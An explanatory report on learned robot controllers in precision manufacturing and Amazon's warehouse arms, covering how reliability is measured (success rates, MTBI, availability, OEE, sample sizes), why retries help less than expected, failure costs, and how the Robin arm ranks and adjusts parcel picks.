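# Learned control in precision manufacturing and warehouse logistics: reliability and human oversight

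## What learned control is and where factories and warehouses use it

Learned control means controlling a robot with a program that engineers have trained on data instead of writing by hand. The program, called a learned controller or policy, takes in sensor readings, usually camera images, and outputs motion commands. Factories and warehouses use learned controllers for jobs that ordinary robot programs do badly, such as lifting one parcel from a heap or pushing a soft cable into a small hole. Related models recognise objects, estimate the quality of a part or forecast traffic among vehicles, but they don't control motion directly; another program or a person acts on the result.

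None of these systems succeeds every time. A site that uses one also needs a way to detect failures, people to finish tasks the robot cannot, and protective equipment that stops the machine before it injures anyone.

### The conventional workcell

A workcell is one robot station: the arm, its tools and sensors, and the equipment around it. Most workcells involve no learning and run on taught waypoints. An engineer steers the arm to each place it will have to reach, typically with a handheld panel, and stores the tool's position and orientation there, which together are called a pose. Between poses the engineer adds discrete actions, such as closing the gripper or switching on a soldering iron. In production the arm replays the list with very little feedback from sensors. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain this method in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*,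 then describe how they departed from it on a motor production line at Neuromeka, the Korean robot maker that employs them.

A scheduler decides which item on the list runs next. Engineers usually write it as a finite state machine, which is a set of named states ("pick motor", "insert first cable", "solder") with rules for moving between them. The cell is in exactly one state at a time. For example, if the gripper sensor detects a part, the cell might go on to "place". If the sensor detects nothing, the cell tries again, and after three empty grips it stops and calls an operator. Retrying and calling an operator are fallbacks, which are actions a system takes when its first method fails. A major advantage of this design is that an engineer can see in advance everything the cell might do next.

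Replaying a pose only works if the part lies where it lay when the pose was taught. Fixtures (clamps, trays and shaped seats) hold each part in that position, and much of what looks like robot accuracy comes from them.

A separate safety controller protects people near the robot. It has its own processor and its own wiring to the emergency-stop buttons and gate switches, and it can cut power to the motors whatever the robot program commands, even if the program contains a mistake. Traditionally, a fence also separates workers from the robot. *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Brad Greenwood, a professor of business at George Mason University, as saying that most automation over the past century has operated away from workers. He is concerned that newer warehouse robots work close to people and can set the pace of their work. In the Neuromeka cell, which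 has no fence, a neural network monitors laser scans of the surroundings, and the arm slows or stops when someone comes near.

### Parts that vary, bend or arrive in a heap

The Neuromeka line shows fairly precisely which tasks fixed programs fail at. Dedicated machines already wound the coils, dipped the circuit boards and welded the stators (the stationary part of a motor). But at one station in the middle, a worker still pushed three power cables into holes in a circuit board and soldered them by hand.

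The motors reach that station in random poses, the holes are not in quite the same place on every board, and the cables change shape as the gripper handles them. The gap between cable tip and hole is 0.3 to 0.6 mm. An industrial arm can typically return to a taught pose within a tenth of a millimetre or better, but it will still miss a hole that has moved by a millimetre since the pose was taught.

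The standard remedy is to measure each part with a depth camera and shift the waypoints to match. This is often enough for large, matte, rigid parts. But Kim and colleagues found depth readings unreliable on the thin or shiny features that mattered in their work: cables, holes and solder pads.

In warehouses, the problem is more often clutter. Amazon's Robin arm lifts single parcels off a conveyor with suction cups and sets them on small vehicles for sorting. Amazon's engineers first tried written rules for choosing the next parcel, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. The largest parcel gives the suction cups plenty of surface, but a smaller one may be lying on top of it. Choosing the highest parcel fails when the highest point in the heap is the corner of a box that is otherwise buried. Engineers can patch such rules, but parcels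 will always pile up in other ways that the rules don't cover.

Shelves of loose goods are harder still for robots. Amazon stores products more or less at random across its movable shelving units, which makes it less likely that several picking stations will need the same unit at once. A book, a bottle and a soft toy may therefore share a fabric bin behind an elastic band, and a robot can reach in only from the front. Fixtures do not solve this problem. Amazon says its Sparrow arm can handle more than 200 million different products. An analysis of the company's robots by btw.media rightly treats that figure as a measure of coverage, given without a success rate.

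### Where learning enters

Learned control rarely replaces the whole conventional program. In the Neuromeka cell, the finite state machine still directs the work, and the arm still replays taught motions wherever the work is regular. The state machine calls the learned controllers as modules, each with defined inputs and outputs, a condition for ending, and a success or failure signal that determines whether the state machine continues or falls back.

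The most common use is recognising objects. One model in the Neuromeka cell separates the motor from its background, and another finds the three holes in the circuit board. After a recognition error, every later step can work perfectly and still act on the wrong thing.

Robin's software uses learning to score possible actions. It generates candidate grasps, and a fairly small model estimates each one's chance of success. Amazon trained the model on more than 394,000 recorded picks. The robot tries the grasp with the highest estimate. The model does not plan the arm's path, so a bad score leads to a poor choice of parcel rather than a strange movement.

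Learned control, in the strict sense, means that a neural network's output becomes the robot arm's next movement. Neuromeka uses it for grasping, cable insertion and soldering.

Other models use a machine's vibration, temperature or current to estimate something that would be slow or expensive to measure, such as the wear on a cutting tool. One use is predictive maintenance, which means servicing a machine when the data point to a coming fault. Computer&Automation's summary of the trends that the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) chose for 2026 lists predictive maintenance and the planning of routes and resources inside warehouses as typical jobs for AI that analyses data.

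The remaining use is routing. Amazon's DeepFleet models forecast where mobile robots will go and where they will get in one another's way, and the company says the models have cut the fleet's travel time by 10 percent. These forecasts can inform the assignment of jobs and routes. Stopping a vehicle in front of a person is a separate function, and btw.media points out that it has to work even when the forecast is wrong.

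### The main methods

Four terms recur in this field. Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are ways of training a controller, visual servoing is a way of running one, and a vision-language-action model is a type of model. Several of these terms can apply to a single system.

Imitation learning trains a controller to reproduce actions that people have demonstrated. Someone guides the robot through the task many times while a computer records images and motions. Training adjusts the controller until its output for each recorded situation matches what the person did next. Small errors can carry the robot into situations that no demonstration covered, so engineers often let the trained controller run, watch where it fails, and record corrections from there. Kim and colleagues added 5 such corrections to 180 ordinary recordings for cable insertion, and added 14 corrections to 36 ordinary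 recordings for soldering.

In reinforcement learning, the controller improves by trial and error. It tries actions, a formula gives the outcome a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. This needs no demonstrations, but it takes a great many attempts, some of them violent. Developers therefore do much of the training in simulation, and the method is poorly suited to a working production line.

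Visual servoing steers a robot by repeatedly comparing its camera image with a target image. In Neuromeka's learned version, a neural network estimates the displacement between the current pose and the goal, the arm moves to correct it, and the cycle repeats with a new image until the two images match. Because the cycle repeats, each estimate can be imprecise. If each correction removes only four fifths of the error, an arm that starts 10 mm off is 2 mm off after one step, 0.4 mm after two and 0.08 mm after three.

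A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large pretrained model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. Developers usually start from a model trained on images and text, train it further on recordings from many robots, and then adapt it with demonstrations of the specific task. VLAs are attractive because one model might serve for many tasks, whereas Neuromeka trained a small separate controller for each.

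### What "high precision" means

Suppliers use the phrase "learned control" for work that differs in scale by a factor of about ten million, and the role of the learned model varies considerably across that range.

| Work | Precision it needs | What the learned model usually does |
|---|---|---|
| Picking and storing parcels and goods | Centimetres | Selects the object and the grasp; sometimes guides the motion |
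| Inserting cables and connectors | Tenths of a millimetre | Produces the motion, inside a hand-written sequence |
| Machining metal | Micrometres to hundredths of a millimetre | Predicts tool wear or the size of the part |
| Making chips | Nanometres | Predicts measurements and proposes process settings |

Storing goods in fabric bins, as Amazon's Vulcan robot does, requires relatively little precision. According to btw.media's account of the company's research, estimates from the robot's cameras alone understated the free space in a bin by 36 mm on average, with a standard deviation of 40 mm. Vulcan can work with errors of that size because it also senses force and has a blade that pushes other items aside. At Neuromeka's cable station, a 36 mm error would be at least sixty times the gap between cable and hole.

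In both of these jobs the learned system controls the robot directly, with nobody approving each movement. Machining and chipmaking mostly use conventional control. A machine tool keeps its cutter on course by reading precise position scales and correcting the motors up to thousands of times a second, using a control law that engineers can analyse mathematically. A lithography machine, which prints the circuit pattern on a silicon wafer, must align each layer with the one below to within a few nanometres, and it also relies on dedicated sensors and conventional feedback. A camera and a neural network would add little to these control loops. Learned models are more useful outside them, for instance in estimating the thickness of a film on every wafer when the factory has time to measure only a few. An engineer, or a conventional controller within limits that engineers have set, then adjusts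 the process. If a supplier advertises AI at micrometre or nanometre precision, buyers may want to check whether the model directly controls any motion.

### Machines that carry and machines that handle

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, and installed over 600,000 new ones that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). The federation forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029. China accounted for 354,000 of the 2025 installations, or 59 percent. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the country's electrical and electronics industry installed 96,400 and its car industry 78,900. Manufacturers worldwide now average 152 industrial robots per 10,000 employees, and those in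 South Korea average 1,066, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026).

An industrial robot in these statistics is a programmable manipulator, usually an arm, that handles, welds or paints objects. Vehicles that carry goods around a building count as service robots, for which the figures are less reliable. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* puts sales of transport and logistics robots at 117,500 in 2025, but this is the total reported by a sample of 238 suppliers, not an estimate for the whole industry, and the sample changes from year to year. The same release reports sales of about 7,000 full-size humanoid robots and notes that most humanoid applications are still specialised and often need a person to operate the machine remotely. None of these totals separates robots with learned controllers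 from robots that replay waypoints, so they give only an upper limit on how many use learned control.

Amazon is the largest single case, with more than 1 million robots in its fulfilment centres, according to The Robot Report, which cited chief executive Andy Jassy's 2026 letter to shareholders. *Amazon robotics lead casts doubt on eye-catching humanoids* (Barfield, 2025) compares that figure with the IFR's count of industrial robots worldwide, then 4.5 million, but the comparison mixes vehicles with arms. 虎嗅网 reported that Scott Dresser, the vice-president in charge of Amazon Robotics, told Ars Technica in an interview published on 12 October 2026 that most of the company's robots transport things and that it has deployed only thousands of arms able to handle goods or packages. Those arms make up less than one percent of the fleet.

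Amazon's carrier robots descend from those of Kiva Systems, which it bought in 2012. Hercules, a low wheeled unit, drives under a set of shelves, lifts it and takes it to a worker, who finds and picks up the product. Proteus moves wheeled carts through areas that people also use. By June 2026 it was moving carts of nearly 400 kg in the loading areas of 25 American centres, according to FashionUnited's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robots*. Amazon states that robots play a part in 75 percent of customer orders, which includes orders where a robot only brings the shelf and a person does everything else.

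The Robin and Cardinal arms handle sealed parcels. Cardinal packs parcels of up to 50 pounds (about 23 kg) into carts, a job Dresser compared to Tetris in the same interview, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). Sparrow and Vulcan handle loose products, which vary the most, and Vulcan has been running since 2025 in Spokane, Washington, and in Hamburg. A newer arm, STARK, lifts full containers from conveyors onto carts. Amazon first tried it in Barcelona and plans to have it at 15 European sites by 2027, according to FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers*.

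Amazon expects its number of robotic arms to more than double during 2026, but it will not use Vulcan more widely until 2027. In October 2025, the company presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several arms at once. According to a note Amazon later added to its announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), Blue Jay was no longer in operation by 25 February 2026, although the company would continue to use the underlying technology.

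## How reliability is measured

Two accurate reliability figures for the same robot on the same day can differ widely because they use different denominators. In an invented example, a picking cell is scheduled to run for eight hours at ten items a minute, and the warehouse sends it 4,200 requests. The software rejects 200 of them, mostly for products the robot cannot grip, and sends those to people. The robot tries each of the other 4,000 once and places 3,960. After 24 of the 40 failures, the cell stops until a worker clears it, which takes two minutes on average, so it runs for 432 minutes and is stopped for 48. After the other 16, the robot puts the item aside and continues. Packers later find that 36 of the placed items are damaged.

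| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt success rate | successes ÷ attempts = 3,960 ÷ 4,000 | 99.0% |
| Request completion rate | tasks finished ÷ tasks assigned = 3,960 ÷ 4,200 | 94.3% |
| Mean time between interventions (MTBI) | operating time ÷ interventions = 432 min ÷ 24 | 18 min |
| Availability | MTBF ÷ (MTBF + mean repair time) = 18 ÷ (18 + 2) | 90.0% |
| Overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) | availability × performance × quality = 0.900 × 0.917 × 0.991 | 81.8% |

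An intervention is any event in which a person must act before the robot can continue. MTBF is the mean time between failures, and here every intervention counts as a failure.

### Attempts and requests

A supplier can raise the attempt success rate just by setting the robot to decline more awkward items, which leaves more of the work to people. The request completion rate shows this because its denominator includes declined tasks. Amazon has reported both rates for one of its robots.

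Both rates count the 36 damaged items as successes. They also depend on what the supplier calls an attempt. If a robot lifts a box on its third try, the supplier could record one success in three attempts or one success in one attempt.

Neither rate includes speed, so *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a benchmark for factory manipulation, distinguishes two hourly figures. The first is the number of opportunities the line offers, which is 720 an hour if a part arrives every 5 seconds, regardless of how the robot performs. The second is good-part throughput, the number of successes divided by the hours observed.

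### Time between interventions

Chip factories have long counted small stoppages. Weidman (2009), in *Practical Reliability Engineering for Semiconductor Equipment*, listed mean time between assists or interrupts separately from mean time between failures (MTBF). Tommoro Robotics' *Habilis-β* (2026) applies much the same idea to learned robots. Habilis-β is a vision-language-action model, and its developers object to the usual practice of scoring such models on single attempts from a carefully prepared start. They run the robot continuously for an hour and report tasks completed per hour and mean time between interventions (MTBI), calculated as total time divided by the number of interventions.

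In the physical test of Habilis-β, a humanoid robot took one object from each of two heaped bins and dropped both into a box passing on a conveyor. An operator recorded an intervention whenever the robot ran out of time on a cycle or needed rescuing. Habilis-β completed 124 tasks in the hour with a success rate of 82.7 percent and a mean time between interventions (MTBI) of 137.4 seconds, or about 26 interventions. A publicly available model, π0.5, completed 19 tasks with an MTBI of 46.1 seconds after ordinary fine-tuning. When the developers gave it the same kinds of training data as Habilis-β, including long recordings in which one cycle runs straight into the next, it completed 79 tasks with an MTBI of 94.6 seconds. Much of the improvement therefore came from the data.

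Staff also handled the bins between interventions, shuffling them after five interventions in a row and refilling them if they were nearly empty and the robot had failed three times in a row. The measurement covered only one hour. If interventions occur at random, a count of 26 is compatible with a long-run MTBI of about 95 to 210 seconds.

Christina Gomez-Terry, vice-president of operations at the warehouse robotics supplier Plus One Robotics, told Robotics & Automation News that designers should plan from the start for at least an hour without human intervention, because features added later to reach that target become patchwork. Habilis-β falls short of that target by a factor of about 26.

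MTBI also depends on the robot's speed. In simulation, a training method that sped up Habilis-β's movements raised its output from 250.5 to 572.6 tasks an hour and its success rate from 76.8 to 78.5 percent. But its MTBI fell from 72.4 to 39.2 seconds, because a faster robot reaches its next failure sooner. A supplier could improve the figure by slowing the robot down, so MTBI means little without throughput. MTBI also doesn't measure how long each intervention lasts, or whether it takes a click on a screen or a technician with tools.

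### Availability and equipment effectiveness

Availability accounts for how long stoppages last but not how often they happen. A cell that runs for 18 minutes between 2-minute stops has an availability of 90 percent, and so does one that runs for 18 hours between 2-hour stops, but the first needs somebody close by all day. Repair time should include the wait for that person to arrive, which may be longer than the repair.

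Availability also has several definitions, as Robinson points out for chip factories in *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?* That industry has a standard, SEMI's *Specification for Definition and Measurement of Equipment Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability*, which covers mean time and mean cycles between failures and gives methods for stating how uncertain they are. Robot suppliers could usefully adopt these methods. The OPC Foundation's *C.2.4 Calculation of the OEE* defines availability as actual production time divided by planned busy time. In the invented shift, this gives the same 90 percent as the MTBF formula. The results differ once the cell also stands idle for changeovers or maintenance, because IBM's *What is overall equipment effectiveness?* counts that time as an availability loss and the MTBF formula ignores it.

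OEE is availability multiplied by performance and quality. Performance compares actual output with what the cell should have made while running, here 3,960 items out of a possible 4,320. Quality is the share of output that is good, here 3,924 out of 3,960. Running time and total output cancel in the multiplication, so OEE equals good items as a share of the 4,800 that the plan allowed for, and a less demanding plan gives a higher OEE. Some of the lost performance was due to the warehouse rather than the robot, because the warehouse sent too few requests to fill the 432 minutes of running time.

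Availability can be an especially misleading measure for learned robots because it may exclude short stops. Efficient Plant's *Do Not Be Misled by OEE* (2004) lists jams and other minor stops as performance losses. Under that convention, a worker could spend all day freeing a robot's gripper while reported availability stayed near 100 percent. The article also criticizes managers who compare unlike machines by OEE or hold every machine to a "world-class" 85 percent.

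### Small failure rates over many operations

A 99 percent success rate is poor by factory standards. A cell making 600 picks an hour fails once every 10 minutes at 99 percent and once every 100 minutes at 99.9 percent. If each failure stops the cell for two minutes, availability is 83 percent in the first case and 98 percent in the second.

A job with many steps requires a higher success rate per step, because every step has to succeed. If steps fail independently, a job of n steps finishes without error with probability pⁿ, where p is the success rate per step. At 99 percent per step, a 50-step job finishes without error 60.5 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, the figure is 95.1 percent, and finishing 99 percent of such jobs without error would require about 99.98 percent per step. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to consecutive jobs: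 a robot that completes 95 percent of jobs gets through 20 in a row only 36 percent of the time, and one that completes 99 percent does so 82 percent of the time.

The outcome of one job often depends on the job before it, because each job starts from whatever state the last one left. When failures cluster, more runs finish without a failure than a formula that assumes independent jobs predicts, and the runs that do have failures have more of them.

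### Why retries help less than the formula suggests

A robot can still finish a job after a failed step if it can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A grasp that works 90 percent of the time would then succeed within three attempts 99.9 percent of the time, so retrying appears to be an easy way to achieve high reliability.

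The cause of the first failure is usually still there on the next try. Suppose a robot picks up 95 percent of items on the first try, and 3 of every 100 items are in clear bags that its camera cannot see. Only the other two failures are due to chance. If each try were independent, the robot would pick up 99.99 percent of items within three tries, but it can never exceed 97 percent, however often it tries.

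In *FAR*, Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026) tested a learned controller on six simulated tasks. It succeeded 47.0 percent of the time on the first attempt. When they allowed up to five attempts, leaving the scene as the failure had left it and returning the arm to its starting pose each time, success rose to 59.1 percent. Independent attempts would have brought it to about 95 percent. The gain varied by task. Success at opening a door rose from 46.7 to 80.7 percent, but success at poking a cube rose only from 36.0 to 37.3 percent, where independent attempts would have given 89 percent. Their own method adjusts the controller after each failure, away from the actions that seem to have caused it, and adds small random changes to the motion. It reached 63.4 percent on average.

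Other studies show more directly that a robot's retries can repeat the same kind of error. *RoboARCade* (2026) tracked the retries of AI agents controlling robots in six configurations. After a failure caused by a wrong approach, 38 to 76 percent of retries took a wrong approach again. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes a cube-stacking robot that retried in about a fifth of its runs. The retries did not raise its success rate because it came in from the same angle and depth each time.

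*Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) gives a counter-example, in which a small home-built arm moved a cube into a tray and back again. Placements attempted straight after a failed one succeeded 8 times out of 13, about the same as the overall 28 out of 47. Many failed placements left the cube beside the tray, so the next attempt began from a new position, which may have made the attempts closer to independent. Thirteen retries are too few to be sure.

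### How many trials a claim needs

If a robot's true success rate is 99.9 percent, the chance that it completes n trials without failing is 0.999ⁿ. This drops to 5 percent at n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, or about 3,000. A robot below 99.9 percent would therefore complete 3,000 trials without a failure less than one time in twenty, which is what "at least 99.9 percent with 95 percent confidence" means. The number of failure-free trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate, so showing 99 percent takes 300 trials and showing 99.99 percent takes 30,000. If there is one failure, showing 99.9 percent takes about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000. Similarly, showing an MTBI of at least one hour with the same confidence takes three hours without an intervention.

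A picking cell can make 3,000 picks in five hours, while a cell that finishes one product a minute needs 50 hours to make 3,000 products. One factory test of learned assembly covered 324 operations. Even with no failures, a test that long could support a claim of only about 99.1 percent reliability.

Good robots can also often fail the test. A robot whose true rate is exactly 99.9 percent passes only 5 percent of the time. A supplier who wants a 95 percent chance of passing needs a robot with a true rate of about 99.998 percent.

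When failures are common, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of trials. At a success rate near 50 percent, ten trials give a margin of about 30 points either way, as *RoboLab* (2026) warns. A hundred trials give about 10 points, and reaching 5 points takes about 380 trials. The approximation breaks down near 100 percent, where it gives a margin of zero for ten successes in ten trials. The Wilson interval, a standard correction, puts the lower limit on the true success rate in that case at 72 percent, according to the table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026).

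### Laboratory trials and factory runs

Robotics laboratories seldom run close to this many trials. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, reviewed 13 well-known papers on learned robot control and found that most used 10 to 20 trials per condition and none gave confidence intervals. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) is more careful than most, reporting 30 trials per task with varied object positions and giving confidence intervals. Its method assembled a gear in 25 of 30 trials (83.3 percent), with a confidence interval of 66.4 to 92.7 percent.

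Comparisons between two controllers need even more data. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a difference between 60 and 70 percent success over 20 trials may be noise. Arkhangelskiy calculates that detecting a true difference of 5 percentage points takes 600 to 1,500 paired trials if each trial is scored only as a success or failure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another survey, cites a warning that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

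Several recent proposals try to get more information from each trial. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, give partial credit, so that a robot that completes most of a task scores higher than one that never moves. Their test compares a new controller with an old one and lets the evaluator stop early. It keeps a running total, which starts at 1 and is multiplied after each pair of trials by 1 + ξ(new score − old score), where ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 that the method sets from earlier results. If the new controller is no better, the total has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator can stop and declare an improvement once it does. On existing robot data, the method cut the number of trials by up to 70 percent compared with tests of fixed size. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) proposes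 supplementing scarce real trials with simulated ones to estimate real performance.

Arkhangelskiy records how long each success takes and compares the whole distribution of times, treating an unrecoverable failure as a task that never finishes. With 25 to 30 runs per object, this method distinguished the models in two of three closely matched pairs. The ranking depended heavily on the choice of summary score, and three different models came first under different reasonable scores. The best model was about seven times slower than a person operating the same robot remotely.

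Another weakness of laboratory testing is that someone resets the scene after each trial, and running more trials does not fix this. In a factory, each job starts from whatever state the last one left. Telrandhe and Sharma's arm succeeded in 10 out of 10 placements when a person positioned the cube, but the same controller succeeded in only 28 out of 47 in continuous operation. An earlier version of the continuous loop failed all five attempts because each began wherever the arm had stopped, while every demonstration had begun from one fixed pose.

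*HolidayFactory 1.0* includes a simulated benchmark built around this problem, with seven industrial tasks such as loading a conveyor or tending a press. Nobody resets the scene between jobs, and the benchmark counts jobs that were completed, failed, timed out or remained unfinished. Because jobs within a run affect one another, *HolidayFactory 1.0* treats the whole run as one observation, even if it contains a thousand jobs over an afternoon. The hour-long Habilis-β run would also count as one observation. The benchmark's developers have tested its scoring with scripted motions but have not yet used it to compare controllers.

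### When a result stops applying

All the sample-size calculations assume that future work resembles the work in the test. Three thousand perfect picks of boxes under steady light are no evidence of how well the system will pick plastic bags, or the same boxes in low winter sun. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* also points out that for claims about unfamiliar products, the sample size is the number of different objects, so 3,000 picks of 20 products are a sample of 20.

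Changes that look trivial to a person can affect a model's performance. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, one model's completion rate differed by 22 points depending on whether the camera and the tote were on the same side or opposite sides. Equipment also changes as it wears. Gomez-Terry describes hoses that tear after about half a million cycles, in different places and in ways that engineers cannot reproduce in the laboratory. Gomez-Terry also names software updates as the second most common source of trouble, after unexpected hardware failures. Avoiding updates works only temporarily, because the graphics processors in the company's vision computers last four years or less.

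Retraining is the hardest change to assess. Editing one waypoint in a conventional program leaves the others unchanged, but new training data can alter a neural network's output in every situation, including those it handled well before. Strictly, the count of failure-free trials restarts at zero after each update. A site can reduce the risk by testing each new version on a fixed set of difficult cases before using it, but this checks only for known problems and does not restore the 99.9 percent claim.

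### What a failure costs

None of these measures distinguishes minor failures from serious ones. In the most minor, the gripper closes on nothing and the robot loses only the time it takes to try again. The time lost varies. Of the 19 failed placements that Telrandhe and Sharma logged, 11 ended sooner than a typical success, while 7 ran close to the 48-second limit. When the arm knocked one cube out of reach, a person took 130 seconds to fix the problem.

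The next kind of failure is a dropped or damaged item, which costs the value of the item and sometimes a clean-up. Success criteria often don't account for such failures. *HolidayFactory 1.0* observes that a robot may receive the same score whether it lowers a part into a fixture or drops it in. Measuring impact or peak pressure would help, but only for materials whose breaking point is known.

An undetected defect is usually worse than a detected one, because the factory keeps working on the bad part or ships it. The robot also records the attempt as a success, so its own statistics miss the defect. Telrandhe and Sharma had to correct their camera-based success detector three times, even though a misplaced cube is much easier to see than a weak solder joint. One problem was that a cube still in the gripper could look as if it lay in the tray.

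The success rate can be very misleading, as an example with invented prices shows. Suppose 10,000 operations produce 100 empty grips that cost 10 cents each, 10 broken items that cost $15 each, and one hidden defect that costs $2,000 when a customer finds it. Halving the empty grips raises the success rate by half a percentage point and saves $5. Preventing the defect saves $2,000 but doesn't change the recorded success rate, because the robot had already recorded that operation as a success.

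Engineers assess the risk of injury separately, because a site cannot trade injuries against throughput or establish by trial that the risk is low enough. Protective functions on industrial robots commonly have to keep dangerous failures below about one in a million hours of operation. Showing that by the rule of three would take three million hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years on one machine. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the failure rates of the components and the way duplicate circuits check each other. No comparable calculation exists for a large neural network, which is one reason the protective stop is normally outside the learned controller.

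## Robot arms that pick and store goods in warehouses

Amazon's robotics researchers have published failure counts for three of the company's warehouse arms. Robin lifts sealed parcels off a conveyor. Vulcan Stow pushes loose goods into the fabric bins of movable shelving units, and Vulcan Pick takes them out again. Learned models interpret the camera images in all three, and in Robin they also estimate which grasp will work. Conventional software still plans most of the arms' movement. The robots succeed in roughly 86 to 98 percent of attempts, which is low by factory standards, so their usefulness depends heavily on how serious each failure is.

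### How Robin chooses a parcel

A conveyor brings a pile of parcels to Robin and stops. The robot picks up one parcel, scans it, places it on a small vehicle and photographs the pile again. Its tool has eight suction cups arranged in an X about 25 cm across, and the software can switch on each cup separately. A pick consists of a contact point, the tool's orientation and the set of cups switched on.

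A neural network first divides the overhead image into segments, one for each soft parcel and one for each visible face of a box, and labels the material. The software then generates candidate picks for each segment. Evaluating a large number of random positions would take too long, so the software uses a shortcut. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. The software fits the largest possible ellipse inside the segment and looks up a precomputed set of picks for an ellipse of that size. Each pick rotates the tool differently and fits as many cups as possible inside the ellipse. If a pick fails a quick collision check, the software replaces it with a random one. This method can miss the best pick, and occasionally none of the candidates is usable even though a usable pick exists.

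Next, the software describes each candidate with a list of numbers, called features. In *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) found four especially useful: the height of the parcel, how closely a flat plane fits its surface, how many cups would be active, and how squarely they would meet the surface. They think the cups seal better on a flatter surface and when they meet it squarely, and that tall parcels pull sideways on the cups as the arm moves. Other features describe the surroundings, such as which parcels lie higher than their neighbours.

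Boosted decision trees turn these features into an estimated probability of success. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features that ends in a number. Boosting trains many trees in sequence, each to correct the error left by the earlier ones. Robin averaged the estimates of five such models, each with 799 to 2,236 trees that were six questions deep. Trees are much faster to evaluate than a typical image network, and engineers can see which features led to a bad estimate.

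The training data contained more than 394,000 picks, of which 59,646 were failures. The researchers included a higher share of failures than the robots normally produce, because at the normal rate a useless model that always predicted success would have been right about 94 percent of the time. This probably makes the raw estimates of success too low, but Robin only needs them in the right order. When comparing one successful and one failed pick near the centre of a parcel, the trees gave the successful one the higher score 75.5 percent of the time. A network given only the image did so 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

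The software then ranks the parcels by their best pick, and ranks the picks within each parcel. A motion planner works down the list and checks whether the arm can reach each pick without a collision. This check comes last because it needs a lot of computing time. The robot executes the first pick that passes. If no pick passes, the robot stops picking from the heap. The method selects the best pick for the current heap, even if removing another parcel would leave an easier heap behind.

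### What the 2023 tests found

The smaller of two tests covered about 179,000 picks. Both the old and the new method ranked uncovered parcels ahead of covered ones, but the old method broke ties by height and the new one by predicted success. The success rate was 95.02 percent with the old method and 96.20 percent with the new one, so the failure rate fell by 23.7 percent. One row of the published table lists 87,700 successes and 3,427 failures out of 90,127 picks, but the successes and failures add up to 1,000 more than that total. A count of 86,700 successes would match both the total and the percentage.

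In the larger test, Li and colleagues ran six methods on Amazon's fleet, with about 1.16 million picks each.

| How the software ranked parcels | Where it placed picks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parcels first, then by height | Near the centre | 92.28% |
| By height only | Near the centre | 92.24% |
| Uncovered parcels first, then by height | Anywhere on the parcel | 90.57% |
| Uncovered parcels first, then by predicted success | Near the centre | 92.78% |
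| By predicted success only | Near the centre | 93.73% |
| By predicted success only | Anywhere on the parcel | 93.10% |

Using the model only to break ties raised success by half a percentage point. Dropping the engineers' rule about covered parcels added almost another point. The researchers suspect that the written rules favored tall, unstable parcels. If the picks were independent, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 0.07 points in samples this large. The improvement from 92.28 to 93.73 percent is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the two written rules in the first two rows could easily be.

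Robin handled up to 5 million parcels a day during the evaluation. At that volume, that improvement would prevent about 72,000 failed picks daily. Most of those failures would have been minor, though, because a parcel that falls back onto the belt only needs another try.

The absolute success rates are harder to interpret. They were 95 to 96 percent in one test and 91 to 94 percent in the other, and Li and colleagues also report 98 percent over more than 200 million picks in production. They do not explain the differences, so the gap between 93.73 and 98 percent is not evidence of progress over time. The fleet test is the best evidence of what learning contributed, because all six methods ran over the same period. Li and colleagues warn that comparing results before and after a change can mislead when the difference is small.

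The researchers also found that many of the model's mistakes came from hardware faults, such as a bad suction cup. The features do not describe these faults, and better ranking cannot fix them. The researchers proposed using the model to monitor the robots' condition. For instance, if an arm keeps failing at picks that the model rates highly, a technician might check its suction cups.

### Adjusting a pick

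The 2023 model could only choose among the candidates it received, even if all of them were mediocre. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, June 2025) presented a second model that moves a candidate to a better position before the robot tries it.

Training began with only 1,000 real picks. Software made several copies of each pick, shifting and rotating each copy by small random amounts. The existing success model scored the originals and the copies. Each original was paired with each of its copies. The lower-scoring pick in a pair became a training input, and the movement from it to the higher-scoring pick became the correct answer. This produced 27,977 examples, which were used to train three models. Two predict how far to move the tool, each in a different direction, and the third predicts how far to rotate it. Applying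 the models repeatedly improves the pick in small steps. In one case, the tool ended up with three suction cups on the parcel instead of two. In another, it moved away from a label that suction might have torn off.

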